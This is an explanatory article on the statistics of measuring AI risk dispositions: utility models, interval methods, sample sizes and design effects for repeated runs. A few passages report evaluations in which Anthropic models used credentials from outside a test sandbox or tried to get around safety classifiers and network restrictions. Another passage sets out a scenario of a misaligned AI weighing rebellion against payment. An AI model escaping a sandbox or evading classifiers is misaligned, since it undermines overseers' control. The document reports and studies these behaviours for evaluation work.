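# Sample sizes and uncertainty in estimating AI systems' risk-taking dispositions

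## What a risk disposition is and what an evaluation estimates

An AI system's risk disposition is its stable tendency to accept or avoid uncertain outcomes across a stated range of situations. It matters most for agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, because their choices determine how much can go wrong before a person notices. Evaluators cannot observe this tendency directly, so they give the system a limited number of test choices and infer the general tendency from what it picks. How reliable the inference is depends on the number of choices, how similar they are, and what exactly the evaluators set out to measure.

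Suppose an AI system can choose between $40 for sure and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip has an expected value, or long-run average payout, of $50. A risk-neutral system chooses by expected value alone, so it takes the flip. A risk-averse system gives up some expected value for more certainty, and takes the $40 if it is averse enough. A risk-seeking system takes the flip, and would still take it if the sure amount were slightly above $50. A system's certainty equivalent for the gamble is the sure amount at which it has no preference between the two options. This is $50 for a risk-neutral system, less for a risk-averse one, and more for a risk-seeking one.

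Interest in measuring AI systems' risk dispositions comes from concerns about both serving users well and safety. Rethink Priorities, in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), asked which risk attitudes should guide an agent that acts on someone else's behalf. People differ in the risks they accept, so an agent can serve its user badly by being too bold or too timid, and a reckless one exposes its developer to legal and reputational liability. Forethought, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), proposed making AIs safer by training them to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Suppose a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, thinks it has an even chance of seizing control of everything. A risk-neutral AI would give up the attempt only in exchange for more than half the universe, but a sufficiently risk-averse one would accept a modest,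 reliable payment. Forethought therefore suggests that frontier AI companies start by measuring how risk-averse their current systems are.

### From one choice to a risk parameter

To measure a degree of risk aversion, the evaluator needs a scale. Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which assigns to each level of wealth w, in dollars, the utility

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw).

The system picks whichever option has the higher expected utility. As the risk parameter α approaches zero, the system becomes risk-neutral, and as α grows, each extra dollar adds less utility.

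Take α = 0.01 per dollar, Forethought's running example. The sure $40 has utility 1 − exp(−0.4), about 0.330. The coin flip has half the utility of $100, about 0.316, so the system takes the $40. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, put this agent's certainty equivalent at about $38: it would accept a sure $39 and refuse a sure $37. With α = 0.005 the order flips, 0.181 for the sure money against 0.197 for the gamble. The switch comes where

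1 − exp(−40α) = ½ [1 − exp(−100α)],

which gives α ≈ 0.0082.

This choice shows only whether α is above or below 0.0082. A system that takes the $40 has an α above 0.0082, which could be 0.01 or 5. A system that takes the flip has an α below 0.0082, so it could be mildly risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Narrowing the range requires more offers. Offering a sure $30 against the same coin flip moves the dividing line to about 0.018, so a system that takes $40 but turns down $30 has an α between 0.0082 and 0.018. This assumes perfectly consistent choices, but real systems sometimes pick the option their utility model ranks lower.

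Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), adding existing wealth to both options multiplies every exponential term by the same factor, so the factor cancels when the options are compared. The evaluator therefore does not need to know how much wealth the system assumes it has.

The parameter can reflect more than one reason for choosing the safe option. Someone might take the $40 because they dislike uncertainty, or because they have little use for the second $50. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) notes that economic models often combine these reasons into one number, although they are conceptually distinct. Forethought counts the second as risk aversion. The distinction hardly matters for predicting choices over money, but it does matter when someone applies the estimate to another good, whose extra units may be worth more or less.

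A single α also may not fit every stake. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models 50/50 gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. The low payoff was always half the expected value, and the high payoff was one and a half times it. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued the gambles at about 5% below expected value at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% below at the highest. Under CARA, a 5% discount on the $10 gamble implies an α near 0.04. A system with that α would value the $10 million gamble at only about $17 more than its low payoff of $5 million, a discount of 50%. The models' caution increased with the stakes far less than a single α predicts, so the definition of a risk disposition has to include a stated range of situations.

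Tests limited to small stakes can also miss risk aversion that matters at large stakes. Forethought considers an AI with α = 0.000001, for which the $100 coin flip is worth about an eighth of a cent less than $50. No practical number of such flips would distinguish this AI from a risk-neutral one. Yet Forethought calculates that about $3.94 million would buy its cooperation if it saw a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance that humans would pay as promised. A risk-neutral AI would not cooperate for any comparable sum.

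### Three quantities that an evaluation can estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity an evaluator sets out to estimate, including the situations it averages over. Studies of risk-taking involve at least three estimands, which are easy to confuse because each is reported as a number for a model.

**The rate of risky choices** is the share of choices, over a stated set of scenarios, in which the system takes the riskier option. "Riskier" only means riskier than the alternative, as *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) makes explicit. In one test item from Dhoot and colleagues' study, the cautious option is an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000, which few people would call safe. The riskier option is a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000.

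The rate also depends heavily on the scenarios. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models appeared cautious, taking the gamble on only 10.8–38.1% of trials in which it had the same expected value as the sure option. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safer option only 2% of the time before they trained it to be risk-averse. This doesn't show recklessness, because the benchmark pits a likely moderate payoff against a less likely but much larger one, and a risk-neutral system should almost never choose the safer option. Mikaelson and colleagues found the same model within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake they tried.

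**A risk parameter**, such as α, is a number in a utility model that the evaluator fits to many choices at once. If the utility model is roughly right, the parameter can be used to predict choices outside the test set. It can also separate explanations that a rate combines. The psychophysics study fitted a model with a loss-aversion parameter, where 1 means that losses and gains of equal size count equally, and got estimates between 0.88 and 1.59. So the models preferred sure options but showed only weak and inconsistent loss aversion, which the rate of gambles taken could not have shown.

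**The rate of rare dangerous actions** is the share of episodes in which a system takes a specified harmful step, such as using credentials nobody gave it. Estimating this rate doesn't require a utility model, but the result depends on how the evaluator defines the action and which situations they test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

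Anthropic also monitored its ordinary internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It called this rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. This rate and the 39% for the same model can both be right, because they count different actions and the 39% comes from situations that Anthropic built to tempt the model.

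All of these quantities can also refer either to the specific questions tested or to the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction for benchmark performance, and it applies equally to risk-taking. "Takes the gamble in 30% of these 40 lotteries" and "takes the gamble in 30% of lotteries like these" may share a best estimate, but the second claim needs a wider interval because a different draw of 40 lotteries would have given a different answer. NIST notes that two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence for a difference across the population remains inconclusive. Claims about disposition nearly always depend on the wider population.

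### Scenarios, episodes and the trouble with a single run

A scenario is one decision problem, such as a particular lottery or a particular agent task. An episode is one run of the system on one scenario, from prompt to recorded choice or finished task. A task family is a group of scenarios built the same way. In one experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues asked a model to choose between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and ran each version 50 times, so the experiment had one task family, eleven scenarios and 550 episodes.

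Evaluators repeat each test because a language model's output is partly random. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software should always pick the most likely token, but in practice some randomness remains. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. For a single configuration, the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate this variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences grew into different strategies.

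Averages over hundreds of tasks hide how much results on a single task can vary between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time. One run per task could not have distinguished those 12 from the 12 it passed only sometimes. These studies measure task success, but a risky action comes from the same sampling process. An agent that deletes a file without a backup in one run may do so in every run, or in one of twenty.

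How much information repeats add depends on the system. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, most of the newer models switched abruptly, always gambling when the sure amount was below some threshold and never gambling when it was above. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often switched gradually, giving mixed answers to identical prompts. Because repeats of one scenario are correlated, the fiftieth repeat of a lottery adds almost no information beyond the first few for a model that switches abruptly, and the evaluator would learn more by writing new lotteries.

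### Priors, posteriors and two kinds of interval

If a system faces a lottery once and takes the gamble, the evaluator has only weak evidence about p, the probability that the system gambles on this lottery.

The Bayesian answer starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before the data come in. An evaluator with no idea of p might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance of observing a gamble in a single run is p, so after observing one, Bayes' rule reweights each value in proportion to p. The updated distribution, called the posterior, has density 2p. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval from about 16% to 99%, which means that, given the model and the prior, p lies in that range with probability 95%. Even ten independent runs with three gambles would give an interval from about 11% to 61%, which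 still includes both a fairly cautious system and one that gambles more often than not.

A 95% confidence interval looks similar, but the 95% describes the procedure used to compute it. If many evaluators repeated the study and each computed an interval the same way, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. People commonly misread the 95% as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

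Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which an interval contains the true value. A nominal 95% interval can have coverage below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues check coverage by simulation: they draw a true rate, generate many artificial datasets from it, compute an interval from each and count how many contain the true rate. They test credible intervals the same way. A credible interval has the right coverage on average when true values are distributed according to the prior, but its coverage can be far too low when they are not. If a dangerous action occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a run of 100 episodes will almost certainly show none. A flat prior then gives a 95% interval from about 0.025% to 3.6%, which misses the true rate of 0.01%. Putting the whole 5% of excluded probability above the interval, so that it starts at zero, fixes this failure, but the upper limit is still about 2.9%,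 nearly 300 times the true rate.

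## How many independent episodes a given precision requires

In the simplest case, a test has n independent episodes, each ending in a risky choice with probability p and a safe choice otherwise. An evaluator can approximate this by drawing a fresh lottery at random from a task family for each episode and running it once. Many test sets are not fully independent, and treating them as if they were can cause large errors. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew 100 maths problems from only 10 templates, and 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the true score just 51% of the time. Episode counts that assume independence are therefore usually minimums.

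### From a count to an interval

Suppose the system makes k risky choices in n episodes. For a given p, the probability of that sequence of choices is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). With a uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to the same expression. Scaled so that it integrates to 1, this is a Beta distribution:

p | data ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1).

If a system chooses the risky option in 14 of 20 episodes, a uniform prior gives a Beta(15, 7) posterior for its rate of risky choices. The posterior mean is 15/22, or 68%, slightly below the observed 70%, because the prior acts like two extra episodes, one risky and one safe. The 95% credible interval runs from 47.8% to 85.4%, a range of about 38 points. The posterior probability that the system chooses the risky option more than half the time is 96%. The interval still extends below 50% because about 3.9% of the probability lies there, and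 the interval excludes only 2.5% at that end.

Three confidence intervals are common alternatives. The textbook one, the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent outcomes are approximately normal. With p̂ = k/n as the observed rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

which gives 49.9% to 90.1% for 14 in 20.

The Wilson interval uses the same approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

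[p̂ + z²/2n ± (z/2n) √(4n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 14 in 20 this is 48.1% to 85.5%, almost the same as the credible interval.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and contains every p that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. Its lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and its upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k). Here the interval runs from 45.7% to 88.1%. Its coverage never falls below 95%, but this guarantee makes the interval wider.

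### Which intervals keep their coverage

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated this five times with new random seeds. For every dataset they computed the credible interval from a uniform prior, the three confidence intervals, and a bootstrap interval based on resampling the observed outcomes with replacement 10,000 times.

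The credible and Wilson intervals kept their nominal coverage even in small datasets. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Wald and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below nominal, and even with 100 observations the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wald formula treats the observed rate as if it were the true one, so the interval shrinks as the observed rate approaches 0 or 100%, and it has no width if a system never takes the risky option. Despite their low coverage, the longest Wald intervals are longer than the longest Wilson intervals in *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018), which examines samples of 100.

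This test favours the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested true rates concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17% while keeping the uniform prior. The credible intervals were then too wide in small datasets, but this problem shrank quickly as the datasets grew. Average coverage can still be good when coverage at particular rates is poor.

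Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, looked for such weak spots while choosing default methods for evalstats, a Python package for analysing small AI evaluations. The simulations used 12 fixed true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each rate and sample size. The Wald interval's average coverage was 69% with 15 observations and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval's average stayed between 94.6% and 96%. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, coverage was 91% for the Wilson interval and 81% for a Bayesian interval.

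With few episodes, a credible interval can exclude a low true rate too often. If the true rate is 2%, about 18% of ten-episode datasets contain at least one risky choice. With a uniform prior, the interval for one risky choice in ten starts at 2.3%, so all of those datasets produce an interval that excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval for one risky choice in ten starts at 1.8%, so it includes the true rate.

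Based on this evidence, evalstats uses the Wilson interval for rates and reports no statistics below 15 observations. A Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), performed about as well on average. Arawjo chose Wilson to keep the package frequentist, reasoning that users find priors hard to specify and that much of the intended audience expects frequentist output. Arawjo adds that some of the Bayesian intervals in the simulations were wider than necessary and that many Bayesian methods take more computation, but grants that posterior probabilities are closer to what practitioners think a confidence interval means.

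These reasons mostly concern software and its users. For a single rate that isn't close to 0 or 100%, the choice of method makes almost no difference. The Bayesian approach has the advantage of extending easily to more complicated models. Neither camp defends the Wald interval for small samples, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 observations.

### Episodes needed for a single rate

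The Wald formula is a poor way to report results from a small sample, but it is simple enough to be useful for planning. Half its width is h = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3.84 p(1 − p)/h².

At p = 50% the product p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of one quarter, and the formula becomes n ≈ 0.96/h².

| Half-width of the 95% interval | Episodes at a rate of 50% | Episodes at a rate of 10% or 90% |
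|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 138 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 384 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,457 |

Halving the half-width takes four times as many episodes. The formula agrees well with the Beta posterior near 50%. For example, a system that makes 48 risky choices in 96 episodes has a credible interval from about 40% to 60%. Fifty episodes, the number Mikaelson and colleagues ran for each version of their token lottery, give a half-width of about 14 percentage points for a rate near 50%.

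Rates near 10% or 90% need only 36% as many episodes as a 50% rate for the same half-width, because outcomes vary less when nearly all of them are the same. But a half-width that is adequate for a 50% rate may be too wide for a 10% rate. An estimate of 10% ± 10 points covers everything from a system that never takes the risky option to one that takes it in a fifth of cases. If the evaluator wants the half-width to be a tenth of the rate, a 50% rate needs ±5 points and 384 episodes, while a 10% rate needs ±1 point and 3,457.

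At low rates the interval is also lopsided. Four risky choices in 35 episodes is an observed rate of 11%, and the credible interval runs from about 5% to 26%, extending about twice as far above the observed rate as below it. For this reason, Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, advises against treating half the expected length of an interval as a margin of error.

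The formula requires a guess at p before the test, and the guess can be badly wrong. Guessing 50% is safe because no other rate requires more episodes. The formula also assumes that the evaluator fixes n in advance rather than stopping as soon as the results look convincing.

### Comparing two systems

Evaluators often want to know whether one system takes more risks than another, or whether a new version is more cautious than the old one. Suppose they run n episodes on each system, with true rates p₁ and p₂ that differ by d. The standard error of the observed difference is

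SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 SE. The test's power is the probability that it does so when the true gap is d. For 80% power, d has to lie 0.84 SE beyond the threshold, because a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, counting everything above the mean. So d = (1.96 + 0.84) SE, and therefore

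n ≈ 7.85 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d² for each system.

With rates of 45% and 55%, the bracket is 0.495 and n is about 390 for each system. Distinguishing two systems that differ by 10 points therefore takes around 780 episodes in total, eight times the 96 needed to estimate one system's rate to within 10 points. Three factors each roughly double the total: there are two systems to test, the errors in both estimates add to the uncertainty in the difference, and 80% power requires a margin beyond the threshold. With only 96 episodes per system, the test would detect a true 10-point difference about 28% of the time.

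Published studies of language models report similar sample sizes. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a requirement of about 393 per group to detect an effect of 0.20 on Cohen's scale, which is almost exactly 10 points when rates are near 50%. The study had 200 per group, enough for 80% power only if the difference was about 14 points or more. Its power for comparing individual models ranged from 42% to 80%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that distinguishing 50% from 57% requires 796 observations per condition. The researchers treated that figure as approximate because the calculation assumed independent observations and their design had repeated measures.

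Bjarnason and colleagues applied the same reasoning to complete runs of their 500 coding tasks. Detecting a difference d with 80% power takes about 15.7 σ²/d² runs per agent, where σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs. At the median σ they observed, 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%. Nine runs are 4,500 episodes, fewer than half of the roughly 9,800 that the two-proportion formula gives for rates near 50%. Fewer episodes are enough because the runs estimate performance only on those 500 tasks, not on the wider population of similar tasks.

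For small samples, a Bayesian comparison avoids the normal approximation. The evaluator draws a few thousand values from each system's Beta posterior, subtracts them in pairs and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the differences. If one system makes 14 risky choices in 20 episodes and another makes 8 in 20, the observed gap is 30 points and the 95% credible interval runs from about −1 to 54 points. The first system has the higher rate in about 97% of the draws, which is an estimate of the probability that its true rate of risky choices is higher.

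Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models, using the same four sample sizes. When the two models' results were independent, Wald intervals for the difference had coverage far below target in small samples, while the Bayesian intervals were accurate at every sample size. The Bayesian intervals were also accurate for the odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) between the models. Inverting Fisher's exact test, the standard frequentist method for odds ratios, gave intervals that were too wide.

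They also simulated paired data, in which both models answer the same questions. In small samples, only the Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage. Pairing helps when the models tend to respond alike to the same scenario, because the scenario's influence then largely cancels out of the difference between them.

Arawjo tested more frequentist methods on paired data and reached a different recommendation, the Bonett–Price interval, which is the default in evalstats. It adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying a normal approximation. Its worst coverage in the synthetic tests was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues, and its false-positive rate was 1.2% instead of 2.3%. But both false-positive rates are well under the nominal 5%, and the Bayesian method detected real differences somewhat more often, 24% of the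 time against 20%. An evaluator who worries more about missing a change in risk-taking than about a false alarm therefore has a reason to prefer the Bayesian interval.

Comparing many systems raises the requirement again. In Arawjo's example, a developer scores eight prompts on the same 20 items, which makes 28 pairwise comparisons. Choosing the prompt with the highest score picks a suboptimal one 43% of the time. With the intervals widened so that all 28 hold at once, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in 3% of random draws of 20 items and 97% of draws of 80. For independent groups, the same correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.1, which increases the number of episodes needed per system to detect a 10-point difference from 390 to roughly 780.

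### Planning when the rate is unknown

Planning for a 50% rate is safe but can waste episodes, which matters when each one is a long agent task. Researchers can instead use a prior to describe beforehand which rates are plausible, then calculate how wide the interval is likely to be.

One way is to choose n so that the credible interval's expected width, averaged over the datasets that might occur, meets a target. Under a uniform prior, every count of risky choices from 0 to n is equally likely, so the evaluator can compute the interval for each count and average the widths. An average width of 20 points, equivalent to ±10, requires just under 60 episodes.

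The average interval width is a poor guide to the width in any one study. With 60 episodes, only about 40% of the possible counts of risky choices give an interval as narrow as 20 points, and all of those counts are near zero or near 60. If the system makes 30 risky choices, the interval is about 25 points wide. *The variation of the posterior variance and Bayesian sample size determination* (Martin and Elster, 2019) found the same weakness in planning based on the average posterior variance. A criterion that also accounted for variation in that variance led to larger samples, which met the precision target much more often.

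Assurance deals with this directly. It is the probability, before the test, that the interval will be no wider than a target w*. Wilson, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies*, developed this version for medical tests, where the unknown rate is the share of sick patients that a test detects. For a Beta(a, b) prior on the rate, the assurance is

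A(n) = Σ C(n, k) B(a + k, b + n − k)/B(a, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n, B is the beta function, and the sum runs over the counts k whose interval is narrow enough. Each term is the probability of observing k risky choices, averaged over the prior. The evaluator picks the smallest n that brings A(n) up to a chosen level such as 80%. Assurance differs from power in that power assumes one particular true value, while assurance averages over all the plausible ones.

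With a uniform prior, each possible count has probability 1/(n + 1), so the assurance is the share of possible counts that give a narrow enough interval. For a 20-point width, 80% assurance requires 89 episodes, and with 93 every possible count meets the target. An evaluator with no idea of the rate therefore saves few episodes compared with the 96 required by the simple formula.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose earlier versions of a system took the risky option about 10% of the time, and the evaluator plans with a Beta(2, 18) prior, which has a mean of 10% and puts 95% of its probability between about 1% and 26%. Then 80% assurance takes about 51 episodes. That is more than the 35 that the planning table gives for a rate of exactly 10%, but far fewer than the 93 that guarantee the target width whatever the results. *Closed form expressions for Bayesian sample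 size* notes that planning for the worst case often leads to unnecessarily large samples.

If the prior is wrong, the calculated assurance will be wrong too. If the new version takes the risky option 40% of the time, 51 episodes would give an interval about 26 percentage points wide. Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026), in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, measured this kind of failure in a simulated epidemic. After transmission changed without warning, the calculated assurance was still 96%, but only 89.4% of the intervals met the target width. Wilson and colleagues recommend recalculating the sample size under different priors and, after collecting the data, checking whether they were improbable under the prior.

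A prior that helps with planning can distort the final estimate. If the evaluator kept Beta(2, 18) for the analysis and then saw 14 risky choices in 20 episodes, the posterior would be Beta(16, 24), with a mean of 40% although the system gambled 70% of the time. Wilson and colleagues allow the evaluator to use earlier information to choose the sample size but leave it out of the analysis. In this example, the evaluator would plan with Beta(2, 18) and compute the interval from a uniform prior, as in the calculation that gave 51 episodes.

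In all of these methods, the evaluator chooses the target width. Manathunga and colleagues recount that the statistician Dennis Lindley objected to this in 1997 and argued for weighing the value of a better estimate against the cost of sampling. That requires both to be in the same units, so an evaluator would have to put a price on misjudging a system's appetite for risk by 10 points. Agreeing on that price is much harder than agreeing on a target width.

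## Repeated runs and related scenarios

Evaluators often run each scenario many times because repeating a scenario takes only computing time, which is easier than writing a new one. But repeats of one scenario are correlated, so a test with 1,000 episodes may be no more precise than one with a few dozen independent episodes.

### Variance between and within scenarios

Suppose an evaluator draws S scenarios at random from a task family and runs each m times. The system makes the risky choice in scenario i with probability pᵢ. Across the task family, these probabilities have mean μ, the rate the evaluator wants to know, and variance σ_b². The outcome of a single run of scenario i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and σ_w² is the average of this variance across the task family.

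The observed rate in a scenario misses μ for two reasons. The scenario's own probability differs from the average, which contributes variance σ_b², and m runs give only a noisy estimate of that probability, which contributes σ_w²/m. Averaging over S independent scenarios divides both by S, so the variance of the overall rate p̂ is

Var(p̂) = σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(Sm).

More repeats reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both.

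The two components add up to μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single episode on a randomly drawn scenario. The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between scenarios:

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²).

ρ equals the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If every scenario has the same probability of a risky choice, ρ is 0. If the system gambles every time in some scenarios and never in the others, ρ is 1. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, σ_b² is 1/12, σ_w² is 1/6 and ρ is one third.

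Replacing σ_b² with ρμ(1 − μ) and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ) gives

Var(p̂) = [μ(1 − μ)/(Sm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that Sm independent episodes would have. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. If some scenarios have more runs than others, using the average number for m is a reasonable approximation. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective number of episodes:

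n_eff = Sm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 20 scenarios, 50 runs of each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 episodes give about as much precision as 64 independent ones.

| Design (ρ = 0.3) | Episodes | Effective number | Half-width of the 95% interval at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios × 50 runs | 1,000 | 64 | ±12.3 points |
| 20 scenarios × 100 runs | 2,000 | 65 | ±12.1 points |
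| 40 scenarios × 50 runs | 2,000 | 127 | ±8.7 points |
| 1,000 scenarios × 1 run | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Adding repeats cannot raise the effective number of episodes above S/ρ, which is 67 for 20 scenarios, because each scenario can contribute at most 1/ρ independent episodes, here 3.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same limit for language models that grade an answer repeatedly. At the median design effect in its data, ten grades of one answer were equivalent to about 1.4 independent grades. Studies that treat each query to a model as a separate subject in effect assume that ρ is 0.

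These widths apply to the rate across the whole task family. For a claim about only the 20 tested scenarios, σ_b² drops out and the first design gives ±2.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that rerunning a fixed set of questions cannot reveal the noise from the choice of questions. A rate of risky choices that barely changes between reruns may therefore still be a poor estimate of the system's tendency across the task family.

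### How strongly repeats are correlated in practice

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for the median model by only 14%. In simulations based on three of the models, 95% intervals that treated all runs as independent contained the true rate for new problems 60–72% of the time.

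Agents vary more from run to run. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times per question on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which tests retrieval across documents. The lowest correlation between runs on the same question was 0.304, for GPT-4o on the 26 hardest GAIA questions. Its 1,664 runs on those questions gave about as much information as 83 independent runs. The paper's formula treats all runs as independent, so in this case it would give a standard error about 4.5 times too small.

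*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks for Anthropic's Sonnet, which gives a correlation of 0.78 between runs of the same task. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore provided about as much information as 407 independent answers.

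| Study | What it repeated | Intraclass correlation | Effective number for 20 scenarios × 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompts asking for names | 0.258 | 73 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA agent tasks | 0.304–0.774 | 63–26 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | FRAMES retrieval tasks | 0.50–0.71 | 40–28 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Programming problems | 0.59–0.95 (median 0.744) | 33–21 (median 27) |
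| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | Agent tasks, Sonnet | 0.78 | 25 |

None of these studies measured risk-taking, so the values are only a rough guide for risk tests. Some risk tests will have higher correlations. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token lottery, a model that always gambled when the sure amount was below some threshold and never when it was above had ρ = 1, so its 550 episodes carried no more information about its average rate of gambling than 11 would have.

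A correlation measured for one quantity does not carry over to another. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 clustered rows of document data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. An evaluator who measures both ordinary gambles and rare dangerous actions has to estimate the correlation, ρ, separately for each.

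### Choosing between more scenarios and more repeats

If new scenarios are freely available, it is best to run each one once. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Spreading the runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

But good scenarios are often expensive, especially agent tasks that need a working environment. Let a scenario cost c_s and an episode c_e, so that the test costs S(c_s + m c_e). Raising S increases the cost and reduces the variance in the same proportion. The best m is therefore the one that minimises the product of the two, which does not depend on S:

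(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_s + m c_e).

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on m. One is m σ_b² c_e, which grows with m, and the other is σ_w² c_s/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

m* = √[(c_s/c_e) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Suppose a scenario costs $10 to write and check, an episode costs 10 cents, and ρ is 0.3. Then m* = √(100 × 2.33), or about 15. The table shows what a $300 budget buys.

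| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Episodes | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 | 64 |
| 15 | 26 | 390 | 75 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 64 |

On this budget, five runs per scenario are as informative as 50, because the money saved on repeats pays for eight more scenarios. With ρ = 0.744, the median in the programming study, the optimum falls from 15 runs per scenario to 6. For an agent task that costs $200 to build and $10 per run, the optimum is about 7 runs at ρ = 0.3 and 3 at ρ = 0.744.

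Rough cost estimates are enough. Zhou and colleagues calculated that using five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3% if their problems cost ten times the price at which five runs are optimal, and by 9% if they cost a tenth of that price.

The evaluator needs an estimate of ρ, which requires at least two runs of some scenarios. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. In their data, a pilot on half the problems predicted the correlation in the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

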